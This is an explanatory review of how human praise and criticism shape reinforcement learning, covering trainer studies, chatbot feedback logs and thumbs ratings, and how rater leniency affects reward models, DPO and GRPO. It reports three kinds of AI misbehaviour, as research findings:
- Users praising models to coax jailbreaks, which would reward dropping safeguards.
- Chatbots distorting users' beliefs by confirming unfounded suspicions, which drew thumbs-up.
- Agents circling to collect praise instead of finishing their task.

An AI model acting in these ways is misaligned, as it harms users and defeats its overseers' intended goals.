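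How to interpret a trainer's feedback depends on which explanation applies. If she gives a reward as encouragement, it carries little information about the last action. If she thinks that praise teaches better, her rewards are reliable and her silence means criticism. If she means the reward as guidance, a standard algorithm credits the wrong action.

### Praise for getting better

Trainers also adjust their standard to the learner, as the workers did who rewarded a once-bad virtual dog for a middling route.

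MacGlashan and colleagues, who ran that experiment, propose that human feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of what the agent usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action, Q is the long-run reward the agent can expect after taking that action, and V is the reward it can expect from its usual behaviour. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 5 and 9. If the agent nearly always picks the worst, V is about 2 and the middle action gets feedback of about +3. Once the agent has learned to pick the best, V is about 9 and the middle action gets about −4. The best action now gets about 0, because it is no longer an improvement on what the agent usually does.

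A trainer who follows this pattern praises generously at the start, when almost anything sensible is an improvement, and praises less as the agent gets better. This could explain why Sophie's trainers praised more than they criticised while the robot was still behaving badly. Their feedback was too generous if the standard was a finished cake, but it may have been fair relative to the robot's usual behaviour. This explains the eight Tetris trainers less well, unless their agents were improving in ways that didn't show up in the final scores.

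Some trainers also became stricter as the agent improved. In the first volunteer study by Loftin and colleagues, 7% of sessions switched from reward-focused to balanced halfway through. The trainers may have started singling out mistakes once the agent was mostly right.

### Rewards as messages

The counts so far treat a reward as something pleasant that the trainer gives the agent. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that people mean it more as a comment on what the agent did. In one of their examples, a mentor praises a student, Allen, for writing short, clear sentences. Allen keeps writing this way after the mentor stops reading his work, because he has taken the praise as information about what good writing is. If he only wanted praise, he would go back to his old style.

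*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested which of these a teacher has in mind, using a three-by-three grid of tiles. A virtual dog started at the bottom left and had to reach a house at the top right. The correct path ran up the left side and along the top, and the dog had to avoid a garden on the four tiles at the bottom right.

The test relies on loops, in which the dog walks most of the path, cuts back through the garden to the start and sets off again. If the rewards along the path outweigh the punishments for entering the garden, a dog that wants rewards will do better by circling than by going into the house. A teacher who thinks of rewards as incentives should therefore avoid creating such a loop, but it is harmless if the teacher uses rewards and punishments to mean "correct" and "incorrect".

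In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs take one step each, which covered every possible move. They responded to each step on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Responses to the six-step loop through the garden added up to +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 people gave at least one loop a positive total.

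Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, reported this experiment again in more detail, along with several new ones. To test whether people saw shocks and treats as incentives but scolding and praise as messages, they gave 40 people a purely physical scale and another 40 a purely verbal one. The result hardly changed, as 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second created profitable loops.

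In the first experiment, the average response across all 24 moves was −0.03, so people did not lean towards praise. Every move in the set had its opposite, such as a step towards the house and the same step back, which gave people about as much to punish as to reward. Only about a tenth of the responses were close to "doing nothing", so there was little hidden criticism. At least in this task, people who judged a balanced set of moves one at a time gave balanced feedback. The lean towards praise in other studies may therefore depend on which moves the agent makes and which of them the trainer chooses to answer.

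Ho and colleagues found one group of 15 people who rewarded the dog for correct steps and punished it for incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded it for being anywhere on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. Simply counting rewards and punishments would make the second group look too generous, but they may have been marking what was allowed, or teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go.

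The second set of experiments tested whether teachers remove the loop as the dog learns. In one, 37 people trained a single dog that the researchers had programmed to improve over eight game days, whatever feedback it received. Rewards for correct steps shrank but stayed positive, and on the last day the average reward for the loop was still +0.67. When a different group of 41 people trained a dog that behaved perfectly for seven days in a row, the loop's average reward fell to +0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. Some teachers therefore do phase out rewards, given enough time. This fits the idea that teachers praise less once good behaviour is no longer an improvement, and weakens the case that they ignore incentives.

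In the last three experiments, with 180 people each, the agents actually learned from the feedback. Four of the six learning algorithms were designed to maximize reward, and the other two treated each response as evidence about which actions the teacher wanted. The agents were dogs that sometimes moved at random in one experiment and dogs that never did in another. In the third, the agent was a four-year-old boy who had to walk to the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet.

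People taught the evidence-based learners the whole task, but they often could only teach the reward-collecting learners to stay on the path, not to finish. Simulated teachers taught all six algorithms the task by giving a large reward only at the goal and punishing wrong turns. The human teachers kept rewarding intermediate steps and did not reduce these rewards for agents that were exploiting them. In the first of the three experiments, they gave slightly more of these rewards to the algorithms that were best at planning.

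This result is compatible with the grid experiment by Knox and Stone, where most trainers of far-sighted robots became more negative than positive, because the two studies measured different things. Ho and colleagues looked at the reward for each correct step, while Knox and Stone compared all the praise in a session with all the punishment. A trainer can keep rewarding every correct step as warmly as before and still punish more than they praise overall if the agent keeps making mistakes.

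## Do chatbot users praise or complain more?

Most studies of the messages people write to chatbots have found more complaints and corrections than praise, the reverse of what most agent-training experiments found. By contrast, the few published figures for thumbs and star ratings are mostly positive. But few users leave these ratings, so the figures depend heavily on which users do.

### Counting complaints in chat logs

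Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback that users give unprompted during a chat. One of them read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models. Of the 223 that were in English and not offensive, 77 contained feedback, with 101 pieces in all.

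| What the user did | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asked for clarification | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Pointed out an error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Pointed out an error only | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the model | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The first four categories count as negative, so there are 92 negatives and 9 positives, a ratio of about ten to one. But many of the 92 are mild. Don-Yehiya and colleagues place requests for clarification between praise and criticism, because a user who asks for more detail implies that the answer was on the right track. Without those requests, the ratio falls to 7.6 to one. It is 3.4 to one counting only messages that told the model it was wrong, and 1.4 to one counting only complaints that offered no correction. With only nine positives,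 a few more or fewer would change these ratios considerably.

The researchers then had a language model search the whole collection for the same five categories. It found 173,859 pieces of feedback, with about 15 negatives for each positive. This ratio is less reliable than the hand count, because on the conversations the researchers had already labelled, only 58 of the 134 pieces of feedback the model reported were correct. The model did not confuse praise with criticism, but it sometimes labelled an ordinary follow-up question as a complaint, as when a user asked whether he could make the chatbot on his own computer. Such mistakes inflate the negative count.

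Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Some came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users were on a website for comparing models, many of them to test the models. The others came from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. Praise was rare in both, including WildChat, which is closer to everyday use. Liu and colleagues labelled the messages by hand for this comparison because a language model, even with their improved instructions, was right only 42% of the time about whether a message in these conversations contained feedback.

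*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) used a narrower definition of negative feedback, based on tone. It sampled 372 Google developers who had used the company's internal coding assistant over nine weeks in spring 2025. A language model classified the sentiment of every message that followed an answer. About 7% of all user messages were negative and 1% were positive. Complaints outnumbered praise even without milder negative feedback, such as calmly rephrasing a request, which presumably counted as neutral.

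That ratio is somewhat uncertain because the software may have mislabeled some neutral messages. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with the software on 85% of negative messages but only 75% of neutral ones. The software labeled three-quarters of all messages neutral. If a quarter of those were really positive or negative, they would make up about 19% of all messages, more than twice the share the software labeled positive or negative.

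A much larger count, based on a sample of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, found more satisfaction than dissatisfaction. An automated classifier checked the user's next message for signs of either. Good interactions outnumbered bad ones by about three to one in late 2024 and by more than four to one by July 2025. The ratio was 2.7 to one even for technical help, so the subject of the conversations can't fully explain the difference from Google's developers.

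Different definitions of satisfaction might explain more of the difference between studies. *WildFeedback* (2024) counts users as satisfied if they show curiosity about something they have just learned, or end the chat on a positive note without asking for more. Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted only explicit confirmation or thanks. The instructions for the ChatGPT classifier are not public, so outsiders can't check how broad its definition was. *How People Use ChatGPT*, Thoughtful Technologist's blog post about the study's methods, also notes that the researchers validated their classifiers on just 149 conversations. The human judges hardly agreed about which interactions had gone well (κ = 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

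### Users who leave without a word

Chat logs miss the reactions of people who got what they wanted and left. A user can only comment on an answer by writing again, and in a third of the conversations in the Google data the developer sent only one message. Conversations with negative sentiment also lasted longer, at about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones.

Suppose nine users get a good answer and leave without comment, while a tenth needs three attempts and complains after each of the first two. The log will contain two complaints and no praise, although nine of the ten users were satisfied with the first answer.

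Users who don't complain aren't always satisfied, though. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their results with a sample of 100 conversations from 2019, when chatbots were much worse. Other researchers had marked 48 chatbot errors in that sample, but users had given only 11 pieces of negative feedback, so most of the errors drew no complaint.

A high ratio of complaints to praise also doesn't prove that users are biased toward criticism, because the complaints may be deserved. In the LMSYS conversations that Liu and colleagues used to compare improved answers, more than half of the original answers came from Vicuna-13B, a small model from 2023. Current models make fewer mistakes, so a ratio of ten to one from those logs may not hold for them.

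### Why users correct more than they thank

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the imbalance is unsurprising, because a correction can get the user a better answer, while thanks are less useful. Nam and colleagues similarly suggest that a developer often has to explain what was wrong before the assistant can fix it, but doesn't have to compliment a working answer before moving on.

People who train an agent, by contrast, want to change how it behaves later, and several of those who taught the baking robot believed that praise would do this best. A chatbot user usually wants an answer now and has no reason to teach the model anything once it has given a good one. Trainers and users may therefore both be giving the kind of feedback they expect to work.

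Users may also feel less need to be tactful with software than with a person. The chat logs are consistent with that idea, but we can't use them to distinguish it from the practical explanation, because correcting a chatbot is both useful to the user and unlikely to hurt anyone.

If usefulness is the main reason, users should praise a chatbot when they think praise will get them something. Liu and colleagues found that many of the LMSYS prompts that drew praise were attempts to jailbreak the model (get it to ignore its safety rules). Users praised the model to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks.

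The researchers compared 1,000 prompts that had drawn praise, 1,000 that had drawn criticism and 1,000 random ones from each collection. In both collections, the prompts that drew praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise the model for going along with improper requests. Training a model on this praise would reward it for dropping its safeguards.

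This describes only some of the praise. The difference in toxicity was small, and the software that sorted the prompts made many mistakes. In WildChat, much of the praise probably came from people who enjoyed a story or a poem, since the prompts that drew praise scored 0.55 for creativity, compared with 0.24 for random prompts. The models refused in fewer than 3% of cases, at about the same rate whether users had praised the answer, criticized it or said nothing about it, so refusals don't explain the complaints.

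### Thumbs and stars

Companies rarely publish the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down for their chatbots. Microsoft released a figure in February 2023, a week after it started testing AI answers in its Bing search engine. Knight's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days* reported that 71% of users gave the answers a thumbs-up, and The Star's *Microsoft’s AI chatbot finds early success in Bing searches* (2023) reported that 71% of testers approved of them. Both wordings suggest that most people clicked a rating button, which is very unlikely. The figure is probably the share of the feedback Microsoft received that was positive. The testers were also unusual, since Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* describes them as a select group with access to a limited preview.

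Google's developers rated only about 200 answers with a thumb, or 0.6% of turns, and Nam and colleagues did not report how many of these ratings were positive. In the 32 cases where a developer clicked a thumb and also wrote a positive or negative message, the two tended to agree. This is some evidence that thumbs reflect what developers thought of the answers, but it doesn't cover developers who never clicked.

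*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions with the chatbot Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers looked for conversations where Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming an unfounded suspicion or writing a message for the user to send to a partner. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But the share was well below average when the conversation showed that the user had already acted on Claude's words or adopted its judgement, often with signs of regret. A rating given during the chat can therefore fail to reflect harm that the user notices only later.

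The same researchers warn that the mix of people who click may change over time. As models improve, fewer users will click to report basic failures, so other kinds of conversation will make up more of the rated data even if they haven't become more common.

Star ratings can be more positive still. *Bridging LMS and generative AI* (2025) reports on Ask ME, a university assistant that answers questions about courses and software. Users rated its answers from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.65. For answers based on one software manual, the ratings were:

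| Rating | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 6.5% |
| 4 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 78.6% |

Amazon's product reviews often have a second, smaller peak at one star, but these ratings don't. The assistant may simply have answered well, since questions about a manual have definite answers. But with so many fives, it is hard to tell a good answer from an excellent one by its rating.

### What clicks reveal about silent users

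A company that sees only thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can badly misjudge how satisfied its users are. Suppose that 9,000 of a chatbot's 10,000 users are satisfied and 1,000 are not. If 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 5% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the company receives 90 positive clicks and 50 negative. Only 64% of the clicks are positive, although 90% of the users are satisfied.

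In general, if a share *s* of users is satisfied, a share *a* of the satisfied users clicks thumbs-up and a share *b* of the dissatisfied users clicks thumbs-down, then:

positive share of clicks = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

For a given share of satisfied users, the positive share of clicks depends only on the ratio between the two click rates. If everyone clicked twice as often, *a* and *b* would both double and the positive share would stay at 64%. With 90% of users satisfied, negative clicks outnumber positive ones once dissatisfied users are more than nine times as likely to click as satisfied ones.

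A change to the app could have that effect without any change in the chatbot. Suppose the company makes complaining easier, so that 10% of dissatisfied users click instead of 5%. The company will then receive 100 negative clicks and still 90 positive ones, so the positive share will fall from 64% to 47%. Anyone who judged the chatbot by these clicks alone would conclude that it had become much worse.

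By the same formula, the Bing figure is compatible with very different levels of satisfaction. If satisfied and dissatisfied testers were equally likely to click, 71% of them were satisfied. The share rises to 92% if dissatisfied testers were five times as likely to click, and falls to 33% if satisfied testers were five times as likely. Published figures on how click rates differ between satisfied and dissatisfied users are hard to find.

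Paid annotators have less of this problem because they are supposed to judge every answer they receive. They can still be too generous or too harsh, but the companies that make the leading chatbots generally don't publish the distribution of their annotators' scores. Some research datasets include individual ratings, though these come from other people working under other instructions. Annotators also spend much of their work comparing pairs of answers, which doesn't give either answer a score of its own.

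Annotators may be less lenient than the managers in the workplace studies, because no employee's pay or promotion depends on the scores they give. This is only a guess by analogy, and it could be wrong if annotators worry about how their employer will react to harsh scores.

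## When does a skew in ratings reach the reward model?

A reward model learns from differences in feedback. If a rater raises every score by the same amount, the differences don't change, and the skew usually disappears or only makes learning noisier. But the model learns something different if the skew favours some answers over others, or if it pushes scores so close to the end of the scale that the differences shrink.

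### Pairwise comparisons

Reward models for chatbots typically learn from pairwise comparisons through a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. This amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

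Now suppose a generous rater adds an amount *b* to both answers:

σ((r₁ + b) − (r₂ + b)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

A rater's generosity cancels out when they compare two answers to the same prompt, even if it varies from prompt to prompt. A rater who is kind about poems and harsh about computer code will still pick the better poem and the better program.

The cancellation carries over to the trained policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that if two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under the usual RLHF objective. That objective rewards high scores and penalises the policy for moving away from the model it started as.

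Some of the skews in the first table cancel when raters pick the better of two answers. If the raters chose according to their scores, the easily pleased rater and the effusive rater would choose correctly in all 45 possible pairs, because their scores keep the answers in the right order. The polite rater, who gives token praise to two bad answers, would get three pairs wrong and tie on three more. The effusive rater could still distort the reward model if her choices were noisy. Because she doubles her praise, she would choose more consistently between two good answers than between two bad ones, and the model would learn larger gaps among the good answers.

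One drawback of the cancellation is that a score means little by itself. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if raters only compare poems with poems and code with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. *CharacterFlywheel* ran into this problem when selecting prompts that were difficult for its chatbot. Choosing the prompts with the lowest average scores produced four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because long conversations scored systematically lower.

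Comparisons also can't remove a skew that favours one of the two answers. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5, but raters like B's familiar format enough to add 1 to its score. They will choose B 62% of the time, and the reward model will learn that B is better by 0.5. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a consistent preference for familiar formats or short answers fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Only circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, don't fit. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the raters were judging quality.

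### Ratings on a scale

In the simplest case, a rating is the answer's quality plus the rater's leniency. Subtracting one answer's rating from another's cancels the leniency if the same person rated both, but if different people rated them, the result includes the difference in their leniency.

Suppose every answer has a quality of 6, a lenient rater adds 2 and a severe one subtracts 1. If the lenient rater sees only formal answers and the severe one only casual answers, formal answers will average 8 and casual ones 5, and a reward model will learn to score formal answers higher even though they are no better. If the developers had assigned answers to raters at random, the difference in leniency would have made the scores noisier without favouring either style. Random assignment is hard when raters specialise, as when doctors rate the medical answers and programmers rate the code.

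More data would not solve the problem. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a standard statistical model of ratings, the many-facet Rasch model, which separates a rater's severity from the quality of what she rates:

log [P(score is c + 1) / P(score is c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the item, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is how hard it is to score well on the aspect she is judging, and τ is how hard it is to move from score *c* to the next one up. If only one rater has seen the formal answers, and she has seen no others, we can add 1 to the quality of every formal answer and 1 to her severity, and the formula will predict the same ratings. So we can't tell from the data whether the answers are good and the rater is severe, or the answers are mediocre and the rater is lenient. To find out, we need both groups of raters to rate some of the same answers,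 or each rater to rate both kinds of answer.

Raters can differ widely in leniency. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, asked 90 online workers to judge the same short clips of a robot trying to press a button. Half clicked "good" or "bad", and the other half gave a number from 0 to 10. In the good-or-bad group, the typical worker's ratings differed reliably from those of 58% of the other workers. In the 0-to-10 group, the figure was 84%.

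Individual workers' leniency also changed over time. The workers saw 100 clips and then, without being told, the same 100 again. The second time, 48 workers were more generous and 26 were harsher, by at least half a point on the 0-to-10 scale or five percentage points on the share of "good" clicks. So even when one person does all the rating, her leniency cancels only approximately, and the change can create a false signal if she sees one kind of answer early and another kind late.

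In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), workers who scored single chatbot answers from 1 to 5 rarely changed their score within a session. A model that used the answer's text and the worker's mouse and eye movements explained only about 5% of the variation in scores. The researchers then asked the workers to compare each answer with the previous one, but this introduced a different skew, with 70% of the comparisons favouring the current answer.

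### How praise flattens the signal from thumbs

Thumbs data usually trains a model to predict the probability of a thumbs-up. Statisticians often work with the log-odds of a probability *p*, which are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If an answer's quality sets the log-odds, uniform leniency adds a constant *b*:

P(thumbs-up) = σ(quality + b)

The model can absorb *b* in its intercept, the part of the prediction that is the same for every answer. A good answer then keeps its full reward advantage over a mediocre one if developers use the log-odds as the reward, but the advantage shrinks if they use the predicted probability. The table shows this for two answers of quality 0 and 1.

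| Raters' leniency (*b*) | P(thumbs-up), quality 0 | P(thumbs-up), quality 1 | Gap in probability | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (severe) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 1 |
| +3 (lenient) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1 |

Lenient raters nearly always give both answers a thumbs-up, so the better one can score only slightly higher. Severe raters also reduce the difference between the answers' scores, because they nearly always give both a thumbs-down.

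A smaller gap can change what the policy learns, because training weighs the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*'s formula for the best policy, training multiplies the odds of the better answer by e^(gap/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model gives the two answers equally often. The trained model then gives the better answer 91% of the time with no skew, but only 57% of the time with lenient raters.

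Training can also slow down. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training takes a long time when the rewards for a model's likely answers vary little, even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly. Their lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Shrinking the gap from 0.23 to 0.03 cuts the variance by a factor of about 60, so the bound rises roughly fourfold if nothing else changes. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. The usual test of a reward model measures how often it ranks two answers correctly. It would not detect this problem because leniency leaves the ranking unchanged.

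Multiplying all the rewards by a constant would restore the gap between these two answers but not the balance between good and bad ones. Suppose a third answer has quality −3. Without any skew, the step from −3 to 0 raises the probability by 0.45, about twice as much as the step from 0 to 1. When leniency adds 3 to the log-odds, the first step still raises the probability by 0.45, but the second raises it by only 0.03, about a fifteenth as much. The trained model then has a strong incentive to avoid terrible answers and little incentive to improve acceptable ones.

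### Ceilings on rating scales

A scale with a highest score flattens the signal more abruptly, because a lenient rater has to give her best answers the same score. Such ties can be common. Two randomly chosen ratings of the university assistant described earlier would both be five stars about 62% of the time. A direct comparison would avoid these ties, since a rater can still say which of two five-star answers she prefers. A severe rater causes the same problem at the bottom of the scale, where she gives poor and terrible answers the same score.

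### Why a constant usually disappears in training

A constant that remains in the reward model's scores may do no harm. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between answer A, which gets a reward of 1, and answer B, which gets 0. A simple learning algorithm with step size 1 raises the log-odds of A by half the reward after trying A, and lowers them by half the reward after trying B. The next table shows what happens if the reward model adds 10 to both rewards, and what happens if the algorithm then subtracts a baseline.

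| Rewards for A and B | Change after trying A | Change after trying B | Average change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| 11 and 10 | +5.5 | −5 | +0.25 | 5.25 |
| 11 and 10, minus a baseline of 10.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |

The average change is the same in every row. The extra 10 pushes the policy towards A whenever it tries A and towards B whenever it tries B, and these pushes cancel on average. But they make each step noisier, so the algorithm would need 441 times as many attempts to estimate the average change as precisely as without the extra 10. Subtracting the average reward removes the constant and, in this simple case, all of the noise.

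The same reasoning holds for more than two answers. Weaver (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a constant baseline changes the noise in the updates without biasing them, and that in a limiting case the best constant is the long-term average reward. According to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the baseline can also depend on the prompt, so an algorithm can also remove generosity that varies by topic.

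Noise can still change which option a learner settles on. In *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), a simulated learner chose among three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0. With lower baselines, which have the same effect as adding constant praise, some runs settled on a worse option. With a higher baseline, or one equal to the policy's expected reward, none of the 15 runs did. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) studied the same family of algorithms and concluded that a baseline helps mainly by making the updates less aggressive. A constant is therefore harmless on average, but a learner that takes large steps from few samples can settle on an early choice because it happened to receive praise.

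Many language models now learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each one against the group. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Four answers with rewards of 6, 7, 8 and 9 have advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. If the reward model scores every answer 2 points higher, the average also rises by 2 and the advantages stay the same. They also stay the same if it doubles every reward, because the standard deviation doubles too. *MO-GRPO* (2025) includes a short proof of both facts. When a group has only two answers, the advantages depend only on which has the higher reward, as *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) notes. GRPO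 then uses the scores much like pairwise comparisons.

Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help if developers add several rewards together before dividing. Suppose one answer gets 1 for accuracy and 0 for friendliness, while another gets 0 for accuracy and 0.6 for friendliness. The accurate answer wins by 1 to 0.6, but if raters double their praise for friendliness, it loses by 1 to 1.2. *MO-GRPO* shows more generally that rescaling one reward can reverse the order of two answers.

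GRPO can't recover differences that a ceiling has erased, either. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. When each reward is simply pass or fail, *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of *N* answers contains both:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − (1 − p)^N − p^N

Here *p* is the chance that an answer passes. With eight answers and a pass rate of 50%, more than 99% of groups contain both passes and failures. If lenient judges raise the pass rate to 95%, only 34% of groups do. Reward models that give finer scores seldom produce exact ties, but dividing by the standard deviation can then magnify trivial differences. In an example from *ViRA* (2026), all 12 answers in a group are correct and one has a tiny extra penalty. That answer's advantage is −3.3, however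 small the penalty, while a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct gets only −1. When generous scores bunch together near the top, GRPO may therefore train the model on raters' minor, arbitrary preferences.

All of these results treat a whole response as one action. When an agent can choose how many steps to take, a constant reward at each step adds up and can change the best policy.

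### What gets through

If users rate stories generously and code harshly, the skew usually affects every candidate answer to a prompt equally, because the prompt fixes the topic. But a chatbot can sometimes change the subject, and a reward model trained on clicks would then reward it for moving to one that users rate generously. The thumbs models in *CharacterFlywheel* also relied too heavily on the mood of earlier turns. This doesn't directly favour one reply over another, since every candidate reply follows the same turns, but the model learns less about the reply it is supposed to judge.

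A skew towards a particular tone is harder to remove, since two answers to the same prompt can differ in tone. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists a known bias towards exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". But in the comparisons that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed, the winning answers were only slightly more positive than the losing ones, and sentiment alone poorly predicted which answer won.

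Confidence seems to matter more. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. When the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models favoured the confident one. The study did not identify the source of this bias, so it may not come from human raters.

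Differences between users or raters reach the reward model if they coincide with differences between answers, as they did for formal and casual answers above. A single rater's state of mind could have a similar effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. A bad mood that lowers every score equally cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula, but distress that makes comforting answers more appealing does not. Averaging over more raters won't remove this effect if they share the same conditions. The paper proposes tests of this hypothesis but reports no results.

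Selective silence can create a preference even when everyone's judgement is fair. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, consider signals such as copying an answer. A user copies it only if she likes it and is also in the habit of copying that kind of answer:

chance of a copy = chance she likes it × chance she copies an answer she likes

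Suppose users like 80% of both factual answers and casual chat replies, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only one in twenty of the chat replies they like. They will then copy 40% of all factual answers and 4% of all chat replies. A reward model that treats every uncopied reply as disliked will estimate that factual answers are ten times as popular. Comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't fully solve this, because a chatbot can often answer in either style, and the comparison will favor the style that people copy more often.

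### Do reward models treat positive and negative words differently?

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten openly available reward models to score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". A token is a word or piece of text that a language model handles as a unit, and these models had vocabularies of roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. In all ten, most tokens scored low and a small number scored far above the rest.

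The researchers then used dictionaries that rate how positive or negative words are. In eight of the ten models, scores changed more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones, so these models separated good from excellent more sharply than bad from terrible. Asking about the "best thing ever" gave the same pattern in nine models.

When the question was about the "worst thing ever", the asymmetry reversed on average, but clearly in only five of the ten models. So these models make finer distinctions among the words that suit the question, rather than having a fixed preference for positive words. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking raters only which answer is better, never which is worse, may encourage this, but they did not test it by training models on both kinds of question.

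The models were also less reliable at ranking things that people dislike. Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with rankings from a website where 12,515 users made about 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the models scored 0.19 for the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest. Most models ranked the Holocaust, which people had ranked last, substantially higher.

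This could be a problem if developers rely on a reward model to steer a chatbot away from harmful answers, since the model would need to distinguish bad answers from worse ones. But RLHF pushes a policy towards high scores, so distinctions between high-scoring answers may matter most in training, as Christian and colleagues acknowledge. One-word answers are also very unlike normal replies, so we can't judge from this experiment how large the asymmetry is in ordinary use.

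A skew in a reward model may not come from the raters. Developers build a reward model on top of an existing language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that some of the reward model's biases come from that base model. The researchers trained reward models on different base models, controlling for the source and quantity of preference data, and their biases still differed. An asymmetry between positive and negative words could therefore come from the base model's training text, where positive words are more common.

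Language models that act as judges can have the opposite asymmetry. *AMEL* (2026) tested how a run of earlier verdicts in a conversation affects the next one, and found that negative verdicts influenced it more than positive ones. To find out why, the researcher changed the question from whether some code was ready for use to whether it should be rejected, so that "no" now meant approval. In GPT-4.1 Nano, a run of "no" answers still had more influence than a run of "yes" answers, though the ratio fell from 1.41 to 1.12, so the word itself seemed to matter. In Llama 3.2 3B, the ratio fell from 1.11 to 0.98, which suggests that the idea of rejection mattered more. Either way, the skew depends on the earlier verdicts, so it won't cancel out if the judge scores two competing answers after different histories.

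## Why can constant praise stop an agent from finishing its task?

If a trainer praises almost every step and the praise stops at the goal, an agent that plans ahead can collect more reward by going round in circles than by finishing. Even equal generosity at every step then skews the agent's choice, because each extra step earns more praise.

### How a loop beats the goal

The problem arises in episodic tasks, where an attempt ends when the agent reaches an end state, such as the goal. The agent then gets no further reward from that attempt, and praise in the next attempt doesn't count towards the decisions it made in this one.

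Suppose a trainer's generosity adds an amount *c* to the reward for every step. Over an attempt of *T* steps, this adds:

c + γc + γ²c + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

The formula holds when the discount factor γ is below 1. If *c* is positive, the total grows with *T*, so generous feedback favours long attempts, whereas a negative *c* favours short ones.

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, named this the positive circuits problem. A positive circuit is a series of steps that brings the agent back to where it started with a net gain in reward. With a discount factor of 1, repeating the circuit forever earns an infinite total, so no finite reward for reaching the goal can match it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a circuit that averages 0.5 per step is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50.

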